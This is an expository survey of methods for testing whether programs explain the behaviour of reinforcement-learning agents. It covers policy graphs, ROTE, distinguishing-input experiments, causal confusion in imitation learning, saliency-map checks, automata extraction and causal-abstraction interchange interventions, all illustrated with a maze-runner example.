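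Other researchers draw a policy graph instead of writing a program. They describe states by a few yes-or-no facts, group the states that share a description, and record how often the agent takes each action in each group and where that action leads. For a runner that follows A, a graph with the single fact "the cell ahead is not empty" might show 99 left turns and one step forward. The one step forward is a sign that the description leaves something out, here the difference between a wall and the goal. In 2021, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao proposed testing such a graph by building a second agent that follows it and comparing the two agents' behaviour. This test has the same strengths and weaknesses as putting a program in control of the maze runner.

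### More reward, less agreement

A program can perform well without being an accurate account of the agent, although one that performs badly where the agent performs well can't be accurate. In another of Garrido-Merchán's tasks, a runner must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in the next room. The task has only 16,944 reachable states, so he could calculate the average reward exactly. In one version, he deliberately stopped the network's training early. He fitted a rule list to the action the network preferred in each state and then edited the list, keeping an edit only if it increased the reward.

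| Rule list | Reward | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| As first fitted | 0.603 | 70.8% |
| After editing | 0.812 | 68.5% |

These figures are averages over the middle half of 15 repetitions, with more weight on states that the network visits often. Editing produced the highest possible reward in 14 of the 15, but it reduced the average agreement with the network. The edited programs always reached the goal, while a runner that took the network's preferred actions failed about 30 percent of the time. Reading the edited program as an explanation would teach us how to solve the task but not why the network fails.

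One of the repairs shows how this can happen. In three of the lists, the rule for walking to the key didn't apply when the runner was next to the door, so a runner that arrived there without the key got stuck. A language model suggested a rule without this exception. Using it raised two of the lists to the maximum reward, and the third needed one more edit. If the network also got stuck at the door, the edit removed a correct part of the explanation.

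Reward and agreement can move apart because disagreements differ in what they cost. Garrido-Merchán uses a known result that makes this exact. Let $J$ be the average total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and let $d(s)$ be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(P) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s:\,P(s)\neq\pi(s)} d(s)\,g(s)$$

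where $g(s)$ is what the program would gain by taking the agent's action once in that state and then continuing as usual. Fidelity counts how often the two disagree and leaves out $g$. When the goal is directly ahead, $g$ is large, so B loses a great deal of reward through one rare disagreement. In a dead end, a runner that turns around with two right turns disagrees twice with a program that makes two left turns, but both get out equally fast. If $g$ is negative, the program earns more by disagreeing.

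Garrido-Merchán writes that fidelity is necessary but not sufficient for good control. The CartPole results support the claim that it is not sufficient. The key task seems to contradict the claim that it is necessary, since the edited programs disagreed with the network almost a third of the time and performed much better.

Transfer results need the same care. In a similar key-and-door task, he fitted programs to networks trained on an eight-by-eight grid, then tested them on two grids of other sizes. Decision trees that used the absolute coordinates of objects scored 0.61 and 0.51 on the original grid and zero on both new ones. The networks scored 0.95 on the smaller of the new grids and 0.98 on the larger. We can therefore reject those trees as explanations, because the networks still work when the coordinates change.

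Garrido-Merchán's Prolog lists also scored 0.95 and 0.99 on the new grids, but this is much weaker evidence that they explain the networks correctly. The lists contain a function he wrote himself to find the shortest path to an object, and a network might reach the key in some other way. Decision trees that used relations between objects transferred about as well as the lists, and on the original grid they agreed with the networks on nearly 99 percent of held-out states, compared with 91 percent for the lists. Garrido-Merchán concludes that fidelity on the original grid is the wrong measure for this task. That is reasonable for someone choosing a controller, but the relational trees are the better-supported account of the networks' actions.

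### ROTE: predicting agents by writing programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* presents ROTE ("Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables"), a method designed to predict behaviour. It is based on the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, so an observer may not need to work out anyone's goals.

A language model writes 30 candidate programs from the agent's record, sometimes with the help of a summary in words. A program can keep track of an internal state, such as "searching" or "carrying a block". ROTE then calculates the weight of each program $P$ from the record $h$ of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$:

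$$p(P \mid h) \propto p_0(P)\prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, P)$$

Here $p_0(P)$ is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. The other factors are the noise probabilities, $1-\epsilon$ for each correct prediction and $\epsilon/(m-1)$ for each wrong one, where $m$ is the number of possible actions. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there are six actions, each mistake divides a program's weight by 45. A program with one mistake in 20 steps then has about 2,000 times the weight of a program with three, if the language model assigned them equal probability. The method tries to replace programs that get none of the 20 actions right, and predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the rest.

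#### Scripted agents and human players

The researchers first tested ROTE on a ten-by-ten grid with walls and coloured blocks, using ten agents they had written by hand. Some agents patrol, for example by moving left until they hit a wall and then right until they hit another. Others plan a route, such as the shortest way to carry a green block to a corner. After watching 20 steps, ROTE predicted the next ten actions with 52 percent accuracy. A language model asked directly for the next action reached at most 34 percent, and a method that infers goals and beliefs reached 20 percent.

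ROTE's accuracy was 52 percent, and guessing among six actions would be right 17 percent of the time, so ROTE clearly learned something. But these agents follow short, fixed programs, so a correct copy of an agent's program should predict almost every action. This suggests that ROTE often had no correct copy among its candidates or gave it too little weight. The language model had only 16 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably do better.

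The researchers considered whether ROTE was accurate only because the agents' behaviour was repetitive. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with how often the agent returned to the same state and 0.06 with how often it repeated an action. They call both correlations extremely low, though this understates the first. Even correlations of zero would not show that the programs contained the agents' rules, because a program can rely on something other than repetition and still be wrong about those rules.

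In the human data, ten people acted out the ten behaviours without seeing the code, and 25 others tried to predict what they would do. Over several steps, ROTE predicted the ten people's actions with 33 percent accuracy, compared with 18 percent for direct prompting. On average, it reportedly predicted people's next actions about as well as other people did. It was better than people at predicting repetitive behaviour, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, but worse at predicting a clockwise patrol or someone moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The ten people had also been told to follow a script, which suits a method that looks for scripts.

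#### A simulated household

The researchers also tested ROTE on a simulated robot that helps with chores, such as finding a plate and cleaning it. A language model controlled the robot, so nobody had written a program for ROTE to recover. ROTE had to predict only the type of the robot's next action, from 19 possibilities. For example, it had to predict that the robot would pick something up, but not what it would pick up. ROTE was right 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for direct prompting.

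#### The same agent in a new environment

In the transfer test, ROTE received 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour in one grid. The researchers then put the same agent in a different grid and used ROTE to predict its next ten actions, without generating new programs or changing the weights of the existing ones. ROTE was still more accurate than the other methods, but less accurate than in the original grid.

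Here the agent's true program is the same in both grids, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from programs that fitted the first grid for the wrong reasons. For example, a program that always turns back at column seven would match a left-right patrol in a grid with a wall at column eight, but fail where the wall is somewhere else. A correct program could also do worse at first. If it starts in the new grid with no record of which way the agent is heading, it may be out of step with the agent until the next wall. The accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, but only the first means the explanation was wrong.

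#### What the inferred programs look like

The researchers had the ten hand-written programs but report no comparison between them and the programs that ROTE inferred. They report only how well the inferred programs predict actions, along with a few samples, which are not encouraging. One program for the grid picks a random direction whenever the agent isn't standing on a block, although none of the ten scripted agents moves at random. In one summary, the language model described a patrolling agent's behaviour as "essentially random exploration". The sample program for the household robot first checks whether exploring is an available action and, if so, explores. If exploring is always available, the later conditions about picking up and placing objects never have any effect, and the program amounts to "always explore", much like program D.

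A few samples aren't enough to estimate how often ROTE finds the right program, but they do show that predicting well on average doesn't justify taking any one of its programs as an account of the agent. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* states in its discussion that the work concerns only predicting actions, unlike methods that infer beliefs and goals. It adds that if beliefs are dispositions to act, as Ryle thought, predicting an agent's internal decision states would amount to inferring its beliefs. But the experiments didn't compare the predicted internal states with the scripted agents' real ones.

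### When forecasting is the purpose

For many uses, predicting actions is enough. A robot that shares a kitchen with someone needs to predict where that person will reach next, but it doesn't need to know what goes on in the person's brain. A program used for forecasting has to meet only the first standard of correctness, which can be tested directly by checking its predictions on new runs. Requiring the program to match the agent's internal steps could even lead to choosing a worse predictor, since a program that describes the main steps correctly but leaves out many small influences may predict less well than one that relies on correlations.

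It is useful to test the program in changed circumstances because correlations can break there, while a program with the right mechanism would arguably keep working. The transfer test does this without any claim about mechanisms. A forecaster who expects the kitchen to stay the same has less need of the test.

However, researchers should test the kind of prediction they need. If they need to forecast collisions, they should report how well the program predicts them, since an average over all steps can hide frequent mistakes near other people. If the program gives probabilities, they should also check that actions given a 70 percent probability occur about 70 percent of the time. They should also compare the program with a neural network trained only to predict. ROTE outperformed such networks in its tests, and its programs make long forecasts quickly once the language model has written them.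 Where a network predicts better, someone who only wants forecasts has no reason to prefer the program.

Successful predictions can also support an explanation, but only against rival programs that would have predicted something else. The runner's step into the goal refutes B, so it can be stronger evidence than the 499 steps before it. We don't have to wait for the runner to get there by chance.

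## Which experiments on the agent's inputs can tell rival programs apart?

We can put the runner directly in front of the goal and see what it does, rather than waiting for it to get there. An intervention is a deliberate change like this to an agent's input or internal state. Interventions on inputs are most useful in states where the programs that still fit the observed behaviour predict different actions, and software can find these states by comparing the programs.

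### Finding a state where two programs disagree

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the programs that are consistent with everything the agent has done so far.
2. Search the permitted states for a distinguishing input, a state in which two of these programs choose different actions.
3. If there is none, stop.
4. Otherwise, put the agent in that state and record its action.
5. Discard every program that chose a different action, and go back to step 2.

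Each round discards at least one program, since two programs that choose different actions can't both match the agent. The experimenter decides which states are permitted, such as every possible window or only those that occur in real mazes.

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) introduced distinguishing inputs in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*. One of their applications was malware whose makers had scrambled the code to stop people from reading it. Anyone can still run such a program on an input and see the output, much as we can with a neural network.

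An input that tells rival programs apart can be found without listing every program consistent with the observations. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) describes a search that starts from one candidate and looks for a second program that gives the same outputs on every input tried so far but a different output on a new one. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues ran this search with a constraint solver, software that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

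The search is manageable because it compares short programs with each other. Together, programs A, B, C and E read only two cells, the one ahead and the one on the right, so we can find every disagreement among them by checking nine combinations of contents instead of 3.4 trillion inputs. Comparing a program with the network, as the teacher in Angluin's method must, is much harder. *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which language models reconstruct hidden functions, needs this kind of comparison to judge their answers. No perfect check exists for general-purpose code, so it uses two testing tools that search for inputs on which the answer and the hidden function differ.

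Suppose a runner that works like A has been through the left-bending corridor. Program D failed at the first bend, which leaves A, B, C and E.

| Test | A | B | C | E | Runner | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal directly ahead | Forward | Left | Forward | Forward | Forward | B |
| Wall ahead, right side open | Left | Left | Forward | Left | Left | C |

A and E choose the same action in all nine combinations, so the procedure stops with both remaining. If the runner had turned right in front of the goal, all four programs would have failed at once. That would also be useful, because it would show that the right program wasn't on the list.

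When the procedure stops, the surviving programs all give the same output in every permitted state. They also match the agent in those states if the language contains a program that does. The runner that adds up points for every wall in its window would probably pass both tests in the table, leaving us with A and E, although both are wrong about crowded windows. The procedure would not test those windows because the programs give the same output there.

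Jha and Seshia (2015) point out in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that guaranteeing the procedure ends is easy when the number of candidate programs is finite, but not when it is infinite. Limiting program length makes the number finite.

### Choosing the most useful test

With a million candidates, the order of the tests matters. If every test eliminates half of the remaining programs, 20 tests are enough to leave one. A test on which one program disagrees with all the others may eliminate only that program.

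A common measure of a test's value is its information gain, the amount by which we expect it to reduce our uncertainty about which program is right. If each program always chooses a definite action, the gain from testing state $s$ is

$$I(s) = -\sum_a w_a(s)\,\log_2 w_a(s)$$

where $w_a(s)$ is the total weight of the programs that choose action $a$ in that state. With the earlier weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent for A, B and C, the programs split 70 to 30 when the goal is ahead, and the gain is 0.88 bits. With a wall ahead and the right side open, they split 90 to 10, and the gain is 0.47 bits. We should test the goal first.

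*Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (2022) trains a neural network to generate inputs with a high information gain. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) prioritises the highest-ranked programs and those that disagree with the currently preferred one, because some distinguishing inputs are much more useful than others. An input that separates two improbable programs, for example, is of little use.

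All this assumes that the agent always does the same thing in the same state, but many trained policies choose partly at random. If a runner follows A 90 percent of the time, a single test has a 10 percent chance of wrongly eliminating A. Repeating the test five times and going by the majority reduces the risk to about 0.9 percent. With a neural network, we can often avoid the problem by reading the probability of each action directly.

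Agents with memory are harder to test because the same window can lead to different actions after different histories. The experimenter has to choose the history as well as the window, and reset the agent between tests so that one test doesn't affect the next.

#### Knowing when another experiment won't help

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began using language models to choose experiments. For studying the mind, Jagadish and colleagues suggest that an automated system could pick the tasks on which candidate explanations' predictions differ most. For physical systems, *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes an earlier system, LLM-ACES, that fits several equations to a process and then chooses the next experiment based on how much the predictions of pairs of equations differ.

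LLM-IDEA calculates why a search has stopped improving. The search may not have found the right model, it may need a better experiment, or there may be no permitted experiment that could settle the matter. A language model proposes the equations and experiments, and ordinary mathematical software checks whether an equation's constants could change without changing any of its predictions. The first data were enough to determine the constants for 60 of the 62 systems in an existing collection. One other system needed an additional starting condition. For the last, a simple electrical circuit, no experiment that the protocol allowed could determine all the constants.

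Shetty and Braga-Neto also examined a benchmark in which AI models predict how objects move in invented worlds and then explain the underlying laws. In two of the worlds, the top mark for the explanation required a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. All 15 attempts that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with five of nine accurate attempts in worlds where the experiments were sufficient. The numbers are small, but the failures are what we would expect if the grader required A and the experiments could only establish "A or E".

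### Testing one program on its own

Even when we have only one program, we can test what it implies about the inputs in two ways. In a relevance test, we change a cell that the program reads, choosing a change that alters the program's action, and check whether the agent's action changes too. In an irrelevance test, we change cells that the program doesn't read and check whether the agent's action stays the same.

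Suppose someone explains a runner with program C, but the runner works like A. At a bend with walls ahead and on the right, we open the right side. C now goes forward, but the runner still turns left, so C fails the relevance test. Now suppose the explanation is A and the runner works like C. The same change makes the runner go forward, although A doesn't read the cell on the right, so A fails the irrelevance test.

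A relevance test should try every possible content of a cell, because a single change can miss a difference between two programs. Suppose A is the explanation but the runner works like B. If we replace the wall ahead with an empty cell, A and the runner both switch from left to forward, so A passes. If we replace the wall with the goal, A switches to forward but the runner still turns left.

The same method could check the 24-step program that Eberhardinger and colleagues printed. In some states, this program turns left only because a certain distant cell is empty. We could put the runner in one of these states and fill that cell with a wall. If the runner still turned left, the yellow colour on that cell in the picture would be misleading.

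An irrelevance test can cover many cells at once. We keep the wall ahead, fill the rest of the window at random and see whether the runner still turns left. If it turns left in all 300 trials, we can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such windows would change its action, though rare exceptions could still exist.

#### Inputs that work together

Changing one cell at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a runner turns left if there is a wall ahead or a wall on the right, and it is now at a bend with both. If we remove only one wall, it still turns left because of the other. We might conclude from testing each wall separately that neither matters, but if we remove both, the runner goes forward.

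Other inputs matter only in combination. A runner that works like C goes forward in an open space. It still goes forward if we add only a wall ahead or only a wall on the right, but it turns left if we add both.

Testing cells one at a time can also miss their combined effect, as the runner with the points shows. When there is a wall ahead and little else in the window, changing any one distant cell moves the total by a point or less, which is too little to change the action. Each distant cell therefore appears irrelevant when tested alone, but in a crowded window the distant cells together can outweigh the wall ahead.

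The remedy is to change several cells at once. Apart from the cell ahead, the window has 24 cells. Testing all 276 pairs of these cells is easy, but there are about 16.8 million possible sets, too many to test easily.

A quicker method works when we already have two states in which the runner acts differently. We list the cells that differ and change half of them in the first state to match the second. If the action changes, the cause is in that half, and otherwise it is in the rest. We then repeat this with the half that contains the cause. Even if all 24 cells differ, five tests are enough to find two states that differ in one cell and lead to different actions. This works however the cells interact, because the action has to change at some point as we turn the first state into the second. It shows that the last cell matters when the others have those particular contents. For a runner that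 works like C, for example, it might show that the cell on the right matters when there is a wall ahead.

Testing a set of inputs together can also miss inputs that matter. If we add one wall that raises the total and another that lowers it, the effects may cancel, and we would wrongly conclude that neither matters. With random fillings, the effects are unlikely to cancel every time.

### Imitators that learned the wrong cause

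*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies how a model can copy an agent's actions while relying on the wrong inputs. In imitation learning, a neural network learns a task from recordings of an expert. Like a fitted program, the network can reproduce the recorded actions without using the inputs that the expert used.

In their main example, a driver brakes for pedestrians, and a dashboard light comes on whenever the brake is applied. An imitator that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule matches the recordings of the driver almost perfectly, because the light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking. On the road, the imitator never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

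De Haan and colleagues created the same problem on purpose by giving imitators an additional input, the expert's previous action. They used two control tasks (MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, and Hopper, a one-legged robot) and three Atari games, where a small symbol on the screen showed the previous action. All the imitators predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings with almost no error. But those with the additional input either needed many more recordings to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the imitators with the additional input played worse even though they predicted the held-out actions better.

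The maze has a similar problem. The runner that moves forward 12 times and then turns left three times repeats its previous action in 13 of every 15 steps. If the maze language let a program refer to the last action, "do the same again" would predict 87 percent of the actions correctly, compared with 80 percent for D.

De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's driving experiment in a realistic video game. Some imitators received the car's recent positions as input and others did not.

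| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Including the history improved the imitators' predictions but made their driving worse. De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings. The results are consistent with that claim, but nobody altered the history to test whether the imitators depended on it.

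#### Finding the right inputs

In MountainCar, recordings of the expert were not enough to identify which inputs influenced its actions. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the expert's next action. The two inputs that influenced the expert gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits. The previous action, which had no influence, gave 0.65 bits, more than one of the real causes. A standard statistical remedy is to measure how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. By that measure all three inputs added almost nothing, because in this task the previous state and action determine the present state.

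They therefore used a version of the procedure with distinguishing inputs. Each of $n$ inputs either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives $2^n$ possibilities. They trained one network that could act as an imitator for any of these possibilities by hiding the other inputs. Then they let a mixture of the imitators act, collected the states that it reached, and scored each state $x$ by

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_G(x),\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(x)\big)\right]$$

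where $G$ is a set of inputs, $\pi_G(x)$ gives the action probabilities of the imitator that uses only those inputs, $\pi_{\text{mix}}(x)$ is the average over all the imitators, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If every imitator chose a definite action and all had equal weight, this would be the same as the information gain $I(x)$. They asked the expert what it would do in the states with the highest scores and favoured the inputs whose imitators gave the same answers.

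In MountainCar and Hopper, this method selected the right inputs and rejected the previous action. It needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which took hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that responds like the expert to every setting of the inputs must depend on the same inputs. This is the second standard of correctness, and it identifies which inputs matter but not the steps that turn them into an action. For example, A and E both depend on the cell ahead.

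The method has two limits that also affect explanations. First, someone must already have divided the observation into meaningful parts. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each became a mixture of all three, the average score after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better). The maze language avoids this problem because its inputs are separate cells, but raw images don't come divided into meaningful parts.

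Second, asking the expert didn't work in the Atari games. A different method worked, which let the different imitators play and favoured the inputs used by those that earned the most reward. This is sensible if the expert plays well and the aim is to play like it. It would be the wrong test for explaining an agent with a bad habit, because it would reject the inputs behind the habit.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these were simplified tasks with a misleading input added by hand. It studies a narrower but widespread form of the problem, in which an imitator infers the previous action from past observations and repeats it. Researchers are still working on this problem. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people look to discourage imitators from relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

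### Checking heat maps by altering the game

Saliency maps are a popular way to explain agents that play video games. They are heat maps of the screen that mark where changes to the image most affect the network's output. They resemble the coloured cells in the maze pictures, and readers tend to conclude from both that the agent acted because of what is in the marked area.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers had checked such conclusions. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with additional experimental evidence.

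Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations on agents they had trained themselves. They used versions of Atari games that let them move objects and change the score during play.

The first explanation concerned Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks, and the map lights up around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the area around the tunnel became brighter for shifts in one direction and dimmer for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. They conclude that the brightness depended at least partly on where the tunnel was.

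In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways. At intervals, they reset it to zero or replaced it with random numbers; in other tests, they fixed it for the whole game or made it count down from 3,000. They recorded the first 1,000 steps of 50 runs. Each alteration changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, which is good evidence that the agent's actions depended on the display. But the brightness of the score hardly changed, and its changes were only weakly correlated with the changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27). The map correctly marked the score as important, but it didn't show how the agent would respond to a different score.

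The third explanation was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. It was proposed because close enemies looked brighter on the map. In 1,000 recorded frames, an enemy's brightness had no consistent relationship with its distance. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. Close enemies had apparently only seemed brighter to the people watching.

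These experiments are better evidence about saliency maps than about the agents. In the tunnel and enemy tests, Atrey and colleagues measured changes in the map rather than the agent's behaviour. An agent could aim at every tunnel even if the map highlighted the area around only some of them. To test the claim about aiming, we would move the tunnel and see whether the agent sends the ball there. The score experiment measured behaviour, and it gives the clearest result about an agent. Behavioural tests are easier when the explanation is a program, because a program predicts a definite action for each altered state.

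### Finding mistakes that ordinary tests miss

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used disagreements between two models to find out what a recurrent network had learned. Their networks read a string one character at a time, update an internal state after each character, and finally accept or reject the string. They aimed to describe such a network by an automaton with few states.

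Weiss and colleagues use Angluin's learner to propose automata. To find counterexamples, they build a second, rougher automaton by grouping similar internal states of the network. When the two automata classify a string differently, the method checks the network's output on that string. If the proposed automaton's answer differs from the network's, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits one of the groups. The internal states only help to suggest which strings to try, so every counterexample is a string on which the proposed automaton and the network differ.

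On seven simple benchmark languages from earlier research, the method recovered the correct automaton each time in less than two seconds. In another 54 experiments, on networks that had learned randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the intended language in 36.

A harder task was to recognise strings with balanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues trained two types of network on it, gave the method 400 seconds, and compared it with a search that tried random strings. For the first network, the method's automaton agreed with the network on 99.98 percent of the training strings, compared with 87.12 percent for random search. For the second, the figures were 99.98 and 94.19 percent. The method's automata handled parentheses nested up to eight deep, while those from random search handled only two or three levels. Almost any random string of letters and parentheses is unbalanced, so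 random tests rarely reach the cases where a simple automaton fails.

The learner learned to handle one more level of nesting from each counterexample. This could go on indefinitely, because no automaton with a fixed number of states can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth. If the surviving explanation grows by one step after every test, an experimenter has reason to suspect that the language used to write the explanations lacks something needed to describe the agent's program.

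One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random search found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. A program that accepts only valid addresses would therefore have had 100 percent fidelity on the test strings, but would have wrongly described the network's behaviour on other strings.

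The method refuted that explanation but didn't find a good replacement. After about three minutes, it produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe this network. They also note that agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either matches the network. In one of the 54 experiments, the method stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

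### States that the agent never meets

The main objection to these experiments is that the agent may never normally meet the altered state, so its reaction there is weak evidence of its reasons in ordinary situations. Suppose a runner has trained only in left-bending corridors. Whenever it faced a wall, there was also a wall on its right, so training never rewarded or punished any action with the right side open. If we open the right side and the runner goes forward, we would discard A and keep C. But the unusual window may have activated a part of the network that plays no role at ordinary bends.

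Atrey and colleagues raise this problem about saliency maps. Software makes these maps by blurring or covering part of the screen, which produces pictures the game could never generate. They note that the network's response to such a picture may not be meaningful, so they changed the state of the game instead and let the game draw the picture. But a change intended to affect one thing can also affect another, which they call a "fat-hand" intervention. For instance, if we move the goal from a side passage to the cell ahead, we change two cells in the window, and the runner may be responding to either change.

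Programs that fit the same record agree in ordinary situations, so a search for states that separate them tends to find unusual ones. Jagadish and colleagues warn that experiments chosen for how well they discriminate often end up on edge cases that are statistically informative but of little theoretical interest.

The objection doesn't apply to the second standard of correctness, which covers what the agent does when someone changes its inputs at will. If C predicts the runner's action with the right side open and A doesn't, C is better by that standard, whatever caused the action. The objection is serious when someone uses the same test to support a claim about the runner's reasons at ordinary bends. The test is some evidence for that claim, because the same network produces the runner's actions in the test and at ordinary bends, but it isn't proof.

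#### Testing only states the agent can reach

One reply is to permit only states that the agent could reach through its own actions. We can still separate A from C under this restriction, without removing any walls, by putting the runner in a straight corridor and turning it to face a side wall. There is now a wall ahead, and the corridor is open on its right. The runner could get into this position with a single turn, although a runner that works like A never makes that turn.

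Restricting the states also makes complete testing possible. In a maze with 50 open cells, the runner has 200 possible combinations of place and direction, and we can try them all. For larger environments, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) limit the explanations in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* to states within a fixed number of moves from a starting point. With five possible actions, ten moves could lead to about 9.8 million states. In a simplified Pac-Man, they found that many routes lead to the same state, so the number grows as if there were only two or three actions. Ten moves would then lead to between about 1,000 and 59,000 states.

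Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only on the state in which a run begins and then let the expert act normally, so all the later states result from its own actions. They use these runs to decide which inputs an imitator should ignore, and prove that under certain assumptions the method never removes an input that influences the expert. The method may still keep some inputs that have no influence.

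All these restrictions leave more wrong programs that we can't rule out. If two cells in a maze always have the same contents, we can't find out which of them the runner uses. If we permit only the states that the runner visits on its own, we can't rule out any more programs than we could by watching it.

#### Stating what was tested

The other reply is to test unusual states as well but report the range. Others can check and use a claim such as "A matches the runner in all 200 positions in this maze" or "A matches the runner in 1,000 windows with up to three altered cells, but not in windows filled at random." The second claim would be quite informative about a runner that works like the one with the points, because it shows roughly where A stops being accurate.

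A statement like this is less satisfying than "the runner turns because of the wall", and the user must still judge whether a planned change falls within the range. The right range depends on that change. A designer who plans to put the goal in the middle of an open corridor needs to test the runner with the goal there, even if the runner has never encountered that situation.

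## How can a program be checked against the agent's internal computation?

Programs A and E choose the same action on every input, so changing the runner's inputs can't distinguish them. But if the runner is a neural network, we can also change the numbers inside it while it is working. The main method for doing this is causal abstraction, in which researchers match each intermediate step of a program to a part of the network, change that part, and check whether the network's action changes as the program predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this method to define what it takes for any system, network or brain, to carry out a particular computation. Causal abstraction provides an experimental test for the kind of internal structure that Evans and Pylyshyn wrote about.

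### Copying a value from one run into another

Causal abstraction treats a program as a set of variables, each of which depends on earlier ones. Program A has one variable between the window and the action, "is the cell ahead a wall?". Program E has two, "is the cell ahead empty?" and "is it the goal?". When E runs as code, it skips the goal test if the cell is empty. But an ordinary feedforward network computes all its signals on every run, so to compare the two, we give both of E's variables a value every time.

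We also need an alignment, which matches the program's variables to parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a division of the low-level variables (here, the network's internal numbers) into separate blocks, one for each program variable, plus a block for numbers that correspond to nothing in the program. Each program variable also has a rule for translating its block into a value such as "yes" or "no".

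The test uses two inputs, called the base and the source:

1. Run the network on the source and record the numbers in one variable's block.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace the numbers in that block with the recorded ones.
3. Let the rest of the network finish its calculation, and note the action.
4. Make the same replacement in the program and compare the two actions.

To separate A from E, we use a run with the goal ahead as the base and a run with an empty cell ahead as the source. We copy only the value of "is it the goal?".

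| | Is it empty? | Is it the goal? | E's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ahead | No | Yes | Forward |
| Empty cell ahead | Yes | No | Forward |
| Goal ahead, after the swap | No | No | Left |

The runner goes forward in both original runs, but program E predicts that it will turn left after the swap, because neither of E's tests now succeeds. Program A predicts that the runner will still go forward, because its only variable, "is it a wall?", is "no" in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. Turning left would therefore be evidence for E, while going forward would be weaker evidence against it, because we may have copied the wrong part of the network.

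A network could pass A's swap tests and still work like E. E's two tests both fail exactly when there is a wall ahead, so a signal in the network that combines their results could pass as A's variable. A would then be a correct but coarser description of the network, and it would leave out the two tests, which an engineer might have to repair.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program choose the same action:

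$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(b_i;\, v \leftarrow s_i) = P(b_i;\, v \leftarrow s_i)\big]$$

Here $b_i$ is the base, $s_i$ is the source, and $v \leftarrow s_i$ means that the variable $v$, or its block in the network, takes the value it has on the source.

A high score can be misleading if the program predicts no change for most of the swaps. Suppose a runner works like A, and we wrongly match E's goal variable to a block that the network never uses, so copying the block never changes the action. The base and the source can each have a wall, an empty cell or the goal ahead, which gives nine combinations. E predicts no change in six of them, so this worthless alignment scores 67 percent. If we draw the pairs from ordinary runs in which the cell ahead is empty 80 percent of the time, a wall 18 percent and the goal 2 percent, it scores about 98 percent. Researchers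 should therefore report separately how often the network's action matches the program's prediction when the program predicts a change.

### Finding the right part of the network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural program compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results.

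For example, in a small handmade network, one unit is positive when the first input is larger than the second, another is positive when the second is larger, and both are zero when the inputs are equal. The variable "do the first two match?" therefore corresponds to whether these two units have the same value.

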